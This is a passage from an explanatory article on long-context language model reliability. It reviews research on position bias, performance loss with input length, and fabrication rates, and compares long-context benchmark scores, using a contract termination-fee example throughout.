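The theory applies best to the invented interest rate, because a model trained on contracts that charge such interest will tend to supply a figure. Whether grading then encourages the guess depends on the test. Some tests, such as MMLongBench-Doc, give credit for recognising unanswerable questions. On these, a model that finds no answer should abstain if the chance that the document doesn't contain one is higher than the chance that its best guess is right. If every test question has an answer in the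 document, guessing is always the better policy. Kalai and colleagues point out that adding a search doesn't change this, because a guess can still earn a point when the search fails.

The $2 million reply from a model that never received Annex F is different because it fits the prompt. It is therefore not an error under the formal definition, which covers only the prompt and the reply. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and a model that assumes they mean mobile phones. Penalising wrong answers would do little here, because clause 12 gives the model no obvious reason to doubt its answer.

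The paper describes a case in which a model lacks a word it needs. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of", it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" without access to "She". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", any trigram model must be wrong at least half the time. A model that receives only the opening pages of a contract has a similar handicap, and changing how its answers are graded would not give it the missing text.

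A model can also give a wrong answer when the text it needs is in the prompt. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted one D. It did better because it processed the supplied text better, without new facts or a greater readiness to abstain. A model that ignores Annex F when the whole contract is in its window also fails to process text it has been given. Neither the bound nor the grading argument explains why it would use page 6 and overlook page 455.

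## Why does it matter where in the document the answer lies?

A model can have the whole contract in its context window, use clause 12 and still overlook Annex F. One possible cause is position bias, a tendency to use text in some parts of the input better than text in others. When a model has this bias, moving a passage changes how often the model answers correctly, even though the words stay the same. In current models, the effect ranges from almost nothing to more than half of the score, depending on the model and the surrounding text.

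### "Lost in the Middle" and its reruns

The best-known evidence is *Lost in the Middle*, which Nelson Liu and colleagues released in 2023. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was high when it came first or last, and lower in between. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude both did much worse with the answer in the middle. The inputs were short by today's standards. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) puts them at up to 6,000 tokens, which is 2 per cent of the example contract.

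Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the design with newer models and different questions. They supplied 20 documents with each question and put the one containing the answer first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. They used 500 questions in each of four languages and reported the gap in performance between each model's best and worst positions.

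| Gap in percentage points | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The smallest gaps may come from chance rather than position bias. Each gap is the best of five scores minus the worst, so even an unbiased model would usually show one. GPT-5.2's gap in English is 2.1 points, or about ten questions out of 500. On this test, the larger models show little of the original problem, at least in English.

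Position can matter even in a very short input. Li and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct option through positions A to D. When the prompt included five example questions with answers but no reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.9 points lower with the correct option at B than at A. Asking it to think step by step, without examples, reduced its largest gap between positions to 5.1 points. With the same instruction, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese.

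### A question hidden among other questions

Newer models did much worse in a test that moved the question itself. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem either at the end of a long input or in the middle. The rest of the input was similar problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated prose. They tested nine models with 50 problems per condition. Results for the four newest, all released by May 2026, depended heavily on the surrounding text.

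| Model | 64,000 tokens of solved problems: end → middle | 8,000 tokens of unsolved problems: end → middle | Same, with the problem in the middle and again at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 68% | 96% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 100% → 44% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% → 96% | 98% → 78% | 98% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 64% | 96% |

Three of the four models did about equally well in both places when the other problems came with solutions. All four did worse in the middle when the other problems were unsolved, even though that input was only an eighth as long. Extended reasoning didn't prevent this. Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune to position bias, but all of these models except GLM-5.1 had extended reasoning switched on.

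The models could solve the problems, since repeating the problem at the end restored their accuracy. Many of them may have mistaken one of the unsolved maths problems around it for the one they were asked to solve. When the problem was in the middle, 76 per cent of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22 per cent when it was at the end.

People usually type questions about a contract after the document, so these large drops don't directly measure how often a model would miss a clause. They matter more when the question comes first or in the middle of the prompt and is followed by hundreds of pages that contain other questions, such as a tender with a questionnaire.

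### How information reaches the last token

Explanations of position bias start with the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called a representation, which at first describes little more than the token itself. In each layer, an operation called attention computes a weighted average of the representations of different tokens. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for tokens that score as more relevant.

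A causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token can draw on the entire input. The model predicts the next token from the last token's representation. A clause on page 6 can affect the answer only if information from it reaches that representation, either directly or through tokens in between.

Suppose an input has three tokens, and each layer replaces a token's representation with an equal average of its own and those of the tokens before it. After one layer, the first token's representation comes entirely from the first token, the second's is half from the first, and the third's is one-third from the first. The second layer averages these three to produce the third token's new representation, so the first token's share of it rises from one-third to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61 per cent. This happens because the first token's information reaches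 the third token by more routes than that of any later token.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which add the result of attention to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it. To approximate this, the right-hand column below uses 90 per cent of the old representation and 10 per cent from attention in each layer.

| Layers | Shares of the first, second and third tokens, without residual connections | The same, keeping 90 per cent in each layer |
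|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 3.3%, 3.3%, 93.3% |
| 3 | 78.7%, 17.6%, 3.7% | 9.8%, 8.9%, 81.3% |
| 10 | 99.8%, 0.2%, 0.0% | 30.4%, 19.4%, 50.2% |
| 100 | 100.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 98.9%, 1.0%, 0.1% |

Without residual connections, the first token has the dominant influence within a few layers. With residual connections, influence plotted by position forms a slight U after ten layers, with the middle token lowest. After a hundred layers, the first token dominates.

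Relative position encoding also makes the attention weights depend on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance, which clearly favours nearby tokens. RoPE, a more common version, rotates the numbers used to compute the scores by an angle that grows with position, and it can also favour nearby tokens, though more weakly.

### Three theories of the U-shape

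Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the first token comes to dominate, as in the middle column of the table, even when the attention weights are unequal. They assumed a causal mask, no residual connections and limits on the size of the network's weights. Under those assumptions, the first token's share approaches 100 per cent as layers are added, and the shares of all the other tokens shrink exponentially. This happens because attention gives every allowed token a weight above zero, so the extra routes from the first token always contribute.

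They then added distance decay. With ALiBi, the distance at which a token has the most influence on the last one is about

x* = t/(eᵐ − 1)

where t is the number of layers and m is the amount by which the score falls per token of distance. With 32 layers and m = 0.01, the peak is about 3,200 tokens back, and with 64 layers it is about 6,400 tokens back. Greater depth moves the peak towards the beginning of the text and stronger decay moves it towards the end.

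This formula has a single peak, so it does not produce a U by itself. Wu and colleagues did obtain a U with a small network that had to find a matching item among eight, but only when the matching item in the training examples was always first or last. Training on such examples rewards favouring the two ends, so the experiment shows that training data can create the pattern, but not that the structure of a transformer must create it.

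Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, object that large trained models do not show the predicted takeover by the first token. Their theory adds residual connections, and describes each layer as

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

Here A contains the attention weights, I leaves each token's representation unchanged, and λ is the share that comes from attention. They prove that the causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens as layers are added, while stronger residual connections and a position encoding that favours nearby tokens each shift it towards late ones. Their proofs assume that, on the whole, later tokens draw on later parts of the text, which was very nearly true of the models they measured. The three effects can combine into a U-shaped pattern, but the theory doesn't prove that they always will.

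Residual connections don't rule out the first token taking over either. In a network with infinitely many layers, later tokens keep some influence if the sum of λ over all the layers is finite, but the first token takes over if the sum is infinite. Any constant λ, however small, has an infinite sum, which is why the right-hand column of the table ends at 98.9 per cent. Real models have a limited number of layers, so the effect depends on how far the process has gone by the last one.

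To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated λ for each layer of ten models with 3 to 176 billion weights, then compared each position's predicted influence with its measured influence. They measured influence by how strongly a tiny change to a token altered the probability of the predicted next token. The error is the average distance influence would have to move for the prediction to match the measurement, as a share of the text's length. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, the error was 0.62 for predictions without residual connections, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the estimated values of λ. The main tests used texts of only 256 tokens, though some used 2,048.

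Because the values of λ came from trained models, Chowdhury argues, this result can't separate the effect of a transformer's structure from the effect of its training. He claims that the U exists before any training. A new network starts with random weights, so all tokens score about equally and attention is close to a plain average, as in the three-token example. Without residual connections, the influence of a token at position x, measured as a fraction of the text's length, is then

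ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹/(H − 1)!

where H is the number of layers. For two layers this is 2.3 a tenth of the way in, 0.69 at the middle and 0.11 at nine-tenths. Residual connections add a spike of influence at the last token. An untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers and half a billion weights ranked the positions almost exactly as the theory predicts (correlation 0.99). Removing RoPE made practically no difference, so distance decay can't be the cause of the U at that stage.

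However, the spike covers just one token, which in a prompt comes after the user's question, not in the last pages of the document. In the trained version of the same model, the extra influence extended over the last 10 to 15 per cent of the tokens. The theory therefore explains why the opening has more influence than the middle before training, but the advantage of the final pages appears to come largely from training.

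### Why low influence need not mean wrong answers

All three theories are mainly about influence, and none predicts how many questions a model will get wrong. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and failed answers to future work, and Chowdhury says his metric doesn't directly measure whether a model finds a fact.

A position's influence on the model's output seems only loosely linked to how well the model answers when the relevant text is there. In Chowdhury's trained model, the most influential position had about 1,000 times the influence of the least, up from about 100 times before training. Yet the scores of the larger models that Li and colleagues tested differed by only 2 to 3 points between positions in English. This comparison is rough because the models differ. An average over many texts can also hide what happens to one relevant sentence, since training lets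 attention pick out particular tokens wherever they are. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained model showed spikes of influence at the joins, including those in the middle.

Even measurements of influence can appear to conflict. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) studied four older models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, mostly with windows of ten words. The last positions in the window became more important from layer to layer, while the first positions had a modest importance that faded. Shuffling the words barely changed this pattern, so it didn't depend on what the text meant.

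This appears to contradict what Wu and colleagues predict because the two studies measure different things. Rahimi and colleagues measured which positions hold useful information after each layer. Since the model makes its prediction from the last position, the information it uses has to be there by the final layer, whichever token it came from. In the ten-layer example without residual connections, the prediction would depend entirely on the third position, although 99.8 per cent of the information there had come from the first token.

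### How much of the window the text fills

After 2023, some researchers found the U-shape and others did not. Veseli and colleagues suspected that the results differed because the text filled more of the window in some models than in others. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and inserted short relevant passages at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text. The whole input filled between 6 and 100 per cent of the window.

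In one passage, John's kitchen has a marble floor and Ethan is in John's kitchen. A retrieval question asked for a stated fact, such as whether John's kitchen has a marble floor. The matching reasoning question asked whether Ethan is in a room with a marble floor.

The U-shape was strongest when the input filled no more than half of the context window. Beyond that, accuracy for passages at the beginning fell to or below the level of the middle, while accuracy for passages at the end remained higher. When the window was full, the models tended to do better the closer the passage was to the end. The pattern changed with the share of the window that was filled, even across models with very different window sizes, so the number of tokens alone doesn't explain it.

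This could reconcile the earlier results. *Lost in the Middle* used inputs of up to 6,000 tokens, which filled less than half of the models' context windows, according to Veseli and colleagues. A later study that found no U used about 100,000 tokens, or 78 per cent of a 128,000-token window. At that length, the early text would have lost its advantage, so the U would have disappeared. This doesn't explain the small gaps in the 2026 rerun, though. Its twenty short documents filled only a small part of a large model's window, where the U should have been easiest to see, so those models have probably improved.

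The paired questions also suggest which step fails. When a model got the retrieval question wrong, it answered the matching reasoning question correctly 35 to 52 per cent of the time, about what guessing yes or no would achieve. When it got the retrieval question right, the figure was 72 to 82 per cent, and for some models position then hardly mattered. Position bias in these tests was mostly a failure to find the passage, not a failure to reason about it. (How errors change with length when the position stays fixed is a separate question.)

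### Four commercial models and the cost of "don't make it up"

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested four of the cheaper commercial models of 2025 on inputs of up to about a million tokens. They inserted invented facts into Balzac's novels, so that the models couldn't answer from stored knowledge, and shortened the novels by summarising them. They tested each model at ten input lengths, from 10 to 100 per cent of its maximum, and placed a paragraph of these facts at ten depths in each. A 30-question quiz covered stated facts, inferences from them, and information missing from the text. GPT-5 mini graded the answers, and a human checker agreed with it on 59 of 60.

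In results averaged over all document lengths, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found nearly every stated fact, wherever it was in the document. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell to about 80 per cent for facts at the halfway point. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the clearest U-shaped curve, with accuracy on inferences close to 50 per cent when the answer was in the middle and higher when it was towards the end.

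The study ran every quiz twice, the second time with an instruction to reply "Not mentioned" if the text neither stated nor implied the answer. The instruction ended with "Don't make it up." The table gives each model's results at its maximum input, averaged over the ten depths, first without the instruction and then with it.

| Model and maximum input | Stated facts right | Inferences right | No fabrication when the text had no answer |
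|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,000,000 tokens | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
| GPT-5 mini, 272,000 | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 175,000 | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 128,000 | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |

For GPT-5 mini at full length, the instruction prevented 17 fabrications per 100 questions without an answer. It also reduced correct answers by 17 per 100 questions about stated facts and by 20 per 100 questions requiring inference. Across all lengths, it prevented about 16 fabrications per 100 and reduced correct answers by less, 6 per 100 for stated facts and 4 per 100 for inferences. The instruction had little effect on Gemini or Claude. Developers therefore have to test such an instruction on the model and at the document length they will use.

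GPT-5 mini's unnecessary refusals occurred mostly when the answer lay in the middle or later parts of texts that filled more than 60 per cent of its maximum input length. Veseli and colleagues had found that late text keeps its advantage in a nearly full window, so their pattern doesn't hold for every model and instruction. It doesn't fit Gemini either, which averaged 99 per cent over ten depths even with a million tokens in the window, too high an average for any region to be weak.

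Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through texts of the maximum length. With the instruction, GPT-5 mini got every question about stated facts and inferences wrong when the facts clustered around the middle. They attribute this failure partly to the difficulty of combining scattered evidence, and note that Claude Haiku 4.5 did badly on inferences even when the facts lay mostly near the two ends. But they ran only one quiz for each arrangement and instruction, so they can't separate the effect of scattering from the effects of position and chance.

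### Position bias and the termination fee

Clause 12 is near the start of the contract and Annex F is near the end. The contract fills 30 per cent of a million-token window, where a U-shaped bias would favour both. It would fill 75 per cent of a 400,000-token window, and a model that behaved like those Veseli and colleagues tested would then be more likely to miss clause 12 than the annex.

When a model that has the whole file answers $2 million, the contract's wording is therefore a more likely explanation than position bias. Clause 12 uses the words of the question and appears to answer it, while Annex F may never mention termination. A model may also favour the earlier of two conflicting statements, as Laya did in one test but not in another.

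A model with a U-shaped bias uses the middle of a long document least, so it would be more likely to overlook an amendment on page 200 than one near the start or end. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) calls it "a non-sequitur" to conclude that the middle should therefore be cut, because text that is hard to use can still be used. Cutting page 200 would remove any chance of the model applying the amendment.

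## How do errors change as the document gets longer?

If the hospital group added 300 pages of equipment lists to the file, clause 12 and Annex F would still set the fee at $800,000, but a model might be less likely to work out the fee correctly. The extra pages give the model more text to search and more figures to confuse with the fee. They can also put clause 12 and Annex F further from the question.

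### The same problems with 30,000 tokens of essays

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models often solve, split each into evidence and a question, and put essays by Paul Graham between the two as filler. The evidence came first and the question last, so position bias should have done little harm. Most of the tests used two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have context windows of 128,000 and 32,000 tokens.

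The problems came from four sources. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GSM8K has school maths problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. The evidence for each GSM8K problem included worked steps, so the model had little left to calculate. Du and colleagues wrote the fourth set, in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them.

In a separate run, the model had to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, the same number as with no filler. But its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2 to 39.0 per cent. Guessing among the four options would score about 25 per cent. Of the 24.2 percentage points lost, 21.4 had already been lost at 7,500 tokens, about 12 pages.

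The gap between copying and solving was even wider for Mistral on the programming tasks. With 30,000 tokens of essays in the input, which nearly filled its context window, the share of tasks it copied exactly rose from 81.5 to 91.0 per cent, while the share it solved fell from 34.8 per cent to zero.

On the school maths problems, however, trouble finding the evidence could explain most of Llama's loss of accuracy, since its exact copies fell by 10.1 points and its accuracy by 12.3. The model was also told to copy the evidence in the copying run but not in the answering run. "Perfect retrieval" therefore shows that the model could find the evidence when told to, but doesn't show that it did so when it answered the question.

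### Filler made of spaces, and filler the model can't see

Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces to remove anything that might mislead the model. They then masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, which were still as far apart as before. In another test, they moved the spaces in front of the evidence, so that the evidence was next to the question.

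Llama's accuracy with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler was as follows.

| Task | No filler | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked filler between | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 96–97% | 11.0% | 48.0% | 47.0% | 77.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86–88% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 66.5% | 78.4% |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 63% | 39.0% | 43.0% | 41.7% | 43.5% |
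| Programming (HumanEval) | 57% | 9.7% | 25.6% | 7.3% | 39.0% |

The causes of the loss evidently differ between tasks. On MMLU, the spaces did nearly as much damage as the essays, so distracting text explains little of the loss. Moving the evidence next to the question hardly helped. On the sums, the essays did far more damage than the spaces, and moving the evidence next to the question reduced the loss from 48 points to 20.

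In one problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. Without filler, the model answered 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it repeated all the conditions and worked out that x2 was 100, but then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not determine x3. This is a false abstention, so the errors that become more common with length aren't always confident wrong answers.

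Du and colleagues conclude that input length alone can hurt a model's performance, even with perfect retrieval and no distraction. They link the loss under masking to a positional bias from training. But their tests removed only one other cause at a time. Masking removed the filler but kept the distance, while putting the spaces first removed the distance but kept thousands of blank tokens that could still draw attention. In a model with relative position encoding, removing both would leave practically the original short problem. Distance and filler, even when blank, can therefore explain the results without treating length as a separate cause. A user who adds pages can't avoid either one, so the practical conclusion is much the same.

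They also ran each experiment only once, which may be why Llama solved fewer programming tasks with masked filler than with spaces it could attend to.

The larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7.0 points on school maths, 3.1 on programming and 1.0 on MMLU, and it still got every sum right. Gemini 2.0 lost 1.8 points on programming and 3.9 on MMLU but gained 6.2 on school maths. The published results for Claude are identical on two of the four tasks, probably because of a copying error, so they aren't reliable. Du and colleagues didn't measure exact copying in these models because some occasionally refused to recite a long input.

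Newer models may lose even less accuracy on longer documents. Pottanigari and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 models with the full text of PDFs and found that accuracy held steady as PDF length increased, though the long and short PDFs came with different questions.

### Copying the evidence into a new prompt

If a long input makes a model less accurate, the model might do better by copying out the relevant passages and answering from the copy. Du and colleagues tested this by having the model copy the passages it needs, then giving it a new prompt that contains only the copy and the question. In one example, the question is what type of film "500 Years Later" and "Manson" both are. The model copies the documents about the two films and, from those alone, answers that they are documentaries.

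This raised Mistral's accuracy on school maths from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent when the input contained 26,250 tokens of essays. Du and colleagues also tried it with GPT-4o on two question sets from RULER, a long-input test in which the model must find the answer in a large collection of documents. The largest gain was 4 points, from 68.4 to 72.4 per cent at 32,000 tokens.

However, the method barely reduced GPT-4o's decline with length. On the same RULER set, its ordinary score fell 8.0 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, from 71.2 to 63.2 per cent, and its score with copying fell 7.8 points, from 73.2 to 65.4. Copying added about 2 points at either length, probably because the model still had to find the passages in the long text before copying them.

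The model also can't use a passage in the second step if it failed to copy it in the first. Du and colleagues left the open models out of the RULER results because those models often failed to copy the right documents and then scored worse than with the ordinary method. In the contract example, a model that copied clause 12 but not Annex F could not reach $800,000. The user could still check the copy and see that the answer came from a single clause.

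### Fabrication in 35 models

All the problems in Du and colleagues' tests have answers, so the results don't show whether a longer document makes a model more likely to invent an answer when the document contains none. Roig measured this in March 2026 with a method called RIKER, which starts with a database of invented people, organisations and facts and uses fixed templates to turn it into documents. The database determines which answers are right and which questions have no answer, so a program can grade every reply without a human or a model as judge. Because the documents are new, a model can't have memorised them in training.

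The questions fall into three groups:

- Some need a fact from one document. Roig calls the share of right answers to these the grounding score.
- Some combine several documents, for example by counting, adding or comparing. Roig reports these separately as aggregation.
- Some are unanswerable probes. They concern either an entity that appears nowhere in the documents or a detail that a particular document leaves out. A question about a supplier the contract never mentions would be the first type, and the question about interest on a late fee would be the second.

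Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 1 billion weights to several hundred billion. All 35 received inputs of 32,000 tokens, 26 also received inputs of 128,000, and 11 also received inputs of 200,000. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperature settings, which control how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. Some models also ran on more than one type of hardware, but the hardware made little difference.

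The table gives the fabrication rate, the share of probes a model got wrong, for some of the models. Each figure is the model's lowest rate at that length across all the temperatures and hardware tested.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
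| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | Not tested |
| Average of the 11 models tested at every length | 23.6% | 26.6% | 39.1% |

The lowest error rate at each length rose from 1.19 to 3.19 to 10.25 per cent. The first two figures are for GLM 4.5, which did not support 200,000 tokens, and the last is for Qwen3 Next. Roig tested Qwen3 Next at all three lengths, and its rate rose much less, from 7.04 to 10.25 per cent.

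The averages in the last row cover the same models at every length. They hardly rose between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens but then jumped by 12.5 points. GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 account for much of that jump. Without them, the averages are 26.3, 29.8 and 34.8 per cent. Fabrication therefore tends to increase with length, but the size of the increase depends mostly on the model.

Accuracy can fall suddenly as a document gets longer, so tests on shorter documents can miss the drop. GLM 4.6 had an overall accuracy of 93 per cent at 32,000 tokens and 86 per cent at 128,000. At 200,000 tokens, its accuracy was 38 per cent and it invented an answer to about seven in ten of the probes.

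In 7 of the 26 models, the fabrication rate was lower at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Several of the seven were weak models that also lost much of their overall accuracy, so they may have given fewer usable answers. That explanation doesn't fit GLM 4.7 as well, because its overall accuracy fell by only 3 points while its fabrication rate fell by 6.

Developers often set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. This gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, but a higher temperature produced less fabrication in 48 of the 90. Temperature had a clearer effect on how often replies looped endlessly. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59 per cent of its replies at a temperature of zero and 0.05 per cent at a temperature of one.

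These rates are limited evidence about real documents. Roig works for a company, Kamiwaza AI, and notes that nobody has replicated the findings with another method. Text from templates is more uniform than a real contract, which could make facts easier to find or similar names easier to confuse. The table gives the lowest error rates from several settings, chosen after the results were known, so a user should expect somewhat higher ones. The longer inputs also contained more documents, so RIKER can't separate the effect of length from that of having more similar facts to mix up.

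### Finding facts and refusing to invent them

A model can be good at finding facts in a document and still often make up answers. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B scored 89.95 per cent on grounding but fabricated answers to 53.04 per cent of the probes. GLM 4.5 Air, at its best settings, scored 91.47 per cent on grounding and fabricated answers to 3.37 per cent of the probes. The two models would score about the same on a test without probes.

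Model size doesn't explain the difference. At 32,000 tokens, the best-case fabrication rate was 40 per cent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, 50 per cent with 70 billion and 27 per cent with 405 billion. Roig suggests that resistance to fabrication depends on how a developer trains a model, because models from the same family tended to have similar rates. The GLM family is an exception. It had low rates at shorter lengths, but two of its models did very badly at 200,000 tokens, so whatever GLM 4.6 had learned in training about declining to answer did not carry over to that length.

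### Why questions that need many facts suffer most

Small drops in accuracy compound when an answer depends on many facts. Suppose a model uses each fact correctly 99 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent. It will answer 98 per cent of two-fact questions correctly (0.99²) and 82 per cent of twenty-fact questions (0.99²⁰). If a longer document lowers the rate for each fact to 97 per cent, accuracy falls to 94 per cent on two-fact questions and 54 per cent on twenty-fact questions.

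Roig's results follow this pattern. As the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's grounding score fell from 92.9 to 81.7 per cent, and its aggregation score fell from 93.1 to 60.7 per cent. Part of the drop in aggregation may have come from the questions getting harder, since counting or adding across a bigger collection can involve more documents.

A question about the termination fee is relatively easy because it requires only two facts. If the hospital group asked for every payment it might owe under the contract, the model would have to find dozens of clauses, and missing one would make the total wrong.

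### How the newest models score

Roig tested open models that were available at the end of 2025. Most published results on long inputs for the leading commercial models come from their developers, and many use MRCR v2 (multi-round coreference resolution). In its hardest common version, a long conversation contains eight similar items, called needles, and the model has to reproduce a particular one, such as the third of eight poems on the same subject.

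Scores have risen quickly. At a million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. Google reported 26.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, according to the trade magazine R&D World. The most recent scores are in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 come from All Things How, a technology site that summarised Anthropic's results.

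| Model | Shorter inputs | Longest inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | 18.5% at 1 million tokens |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not given | 26.3% at 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% at 256,000 | 76–78% at 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% at 256,000 | 32.2% at 1 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% at 256,000–512,000 | 73.8% at 512,000–1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% at 256,000–512,000 | 96.3% at 512,000–1 million |

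Comparisons between companies are rough, because OpenAI reports scores for ranges of length and uses each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort. Independent confirmation is also scarce. In May 2026, LLM Stats' collection of published scores, *MRCR v2 (8-needle)*, listed eight models, and all eight scores came from the developers. Even so, the gap between 18.5 and 96.3 per cent is far too large to come from differences in reporting. On this kind of search, a model can now use nearly all of a million-token window.

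However, a newer model can do worse. Opus 4.7 scored far below Opus 4.6 at both lengths, although it did better on several programming and vision tests. A company that upgraded for those reasons could have ended up with worse answers about long documents.

GraphWalks tests the ability to combine facts. The model is given a list of links in a large network and has to do a breadth-first search, finding everything one link from a starting point, then everything two links away, and so on. Missing a link early can make all the later steps wrong. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, which covers inputs of more than 128,000 tokens, listed scores of 80.0 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, 61.5 for Opus 4.6 and 45.4 for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 scored over 90 per cent at 256,000 tokens on MRCR, which tests finding an item, so that is a different skill from following a chain of links. These scores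 predate GPT-6 Astra.

Developers also change which tests they report. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests at release, included both MRCR and GraphWalks. The "Long context" sections of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 include only ProgramBench. In ProgramBench, a model receives a finished program and its documentation but not the source code, and has to write code that behaves the same way. Opus 5 passed 83 per cent of the hidden tests after one session of up to a million tokens and 93 per cent after five sessions.

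Anthropic regards this as a strong measure of long-context programming, and it does require a model to keep track of a lot of material. But a programmer can run the original program to see whether the new one matches it, while someone who asks about a termination fee has no comparable way to check the answer.

| Test | What the model has to do | Main ability measured | Counts fabrication? |
|---|---|---|---|
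| MRCR v2 | Reproduce one of eight similar items | Finding a passage | No |
| GraphWalks | Follow links through a network | Combining many facts | No |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program over long sessions | Combining facts in programming work | No |
| RIKER | Answer questions about invented documents | Finding and combining, scored separately | Yes |

(LongBench v2 is closer to ordinary reading. Roig describes it as a set of human-annotated tasks in six categories, on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words.)

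A near-perfect MRCR score doesn't indicate how often a model invents a clause that isn't in the file. In Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's tests at a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash found nearly every stated fact but made up an answer 14 per cent of the time when the text had none. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 4.2 per cent on an internal hallucination test, down from 12.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that test appears to measure false claims about the model's own abilities rather than about documents.

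A more accurate model doesn't necessarily invent fewer claims either. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but invented factual claims slightly more often. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. These findings aren't specific to long documents.

### Advertised and usable length

GPT-6 Astra's advertised window is one million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. A model's usable length is the longest input at which it still meets a given standard. This length depends on the task and on how many errors the user can accept.

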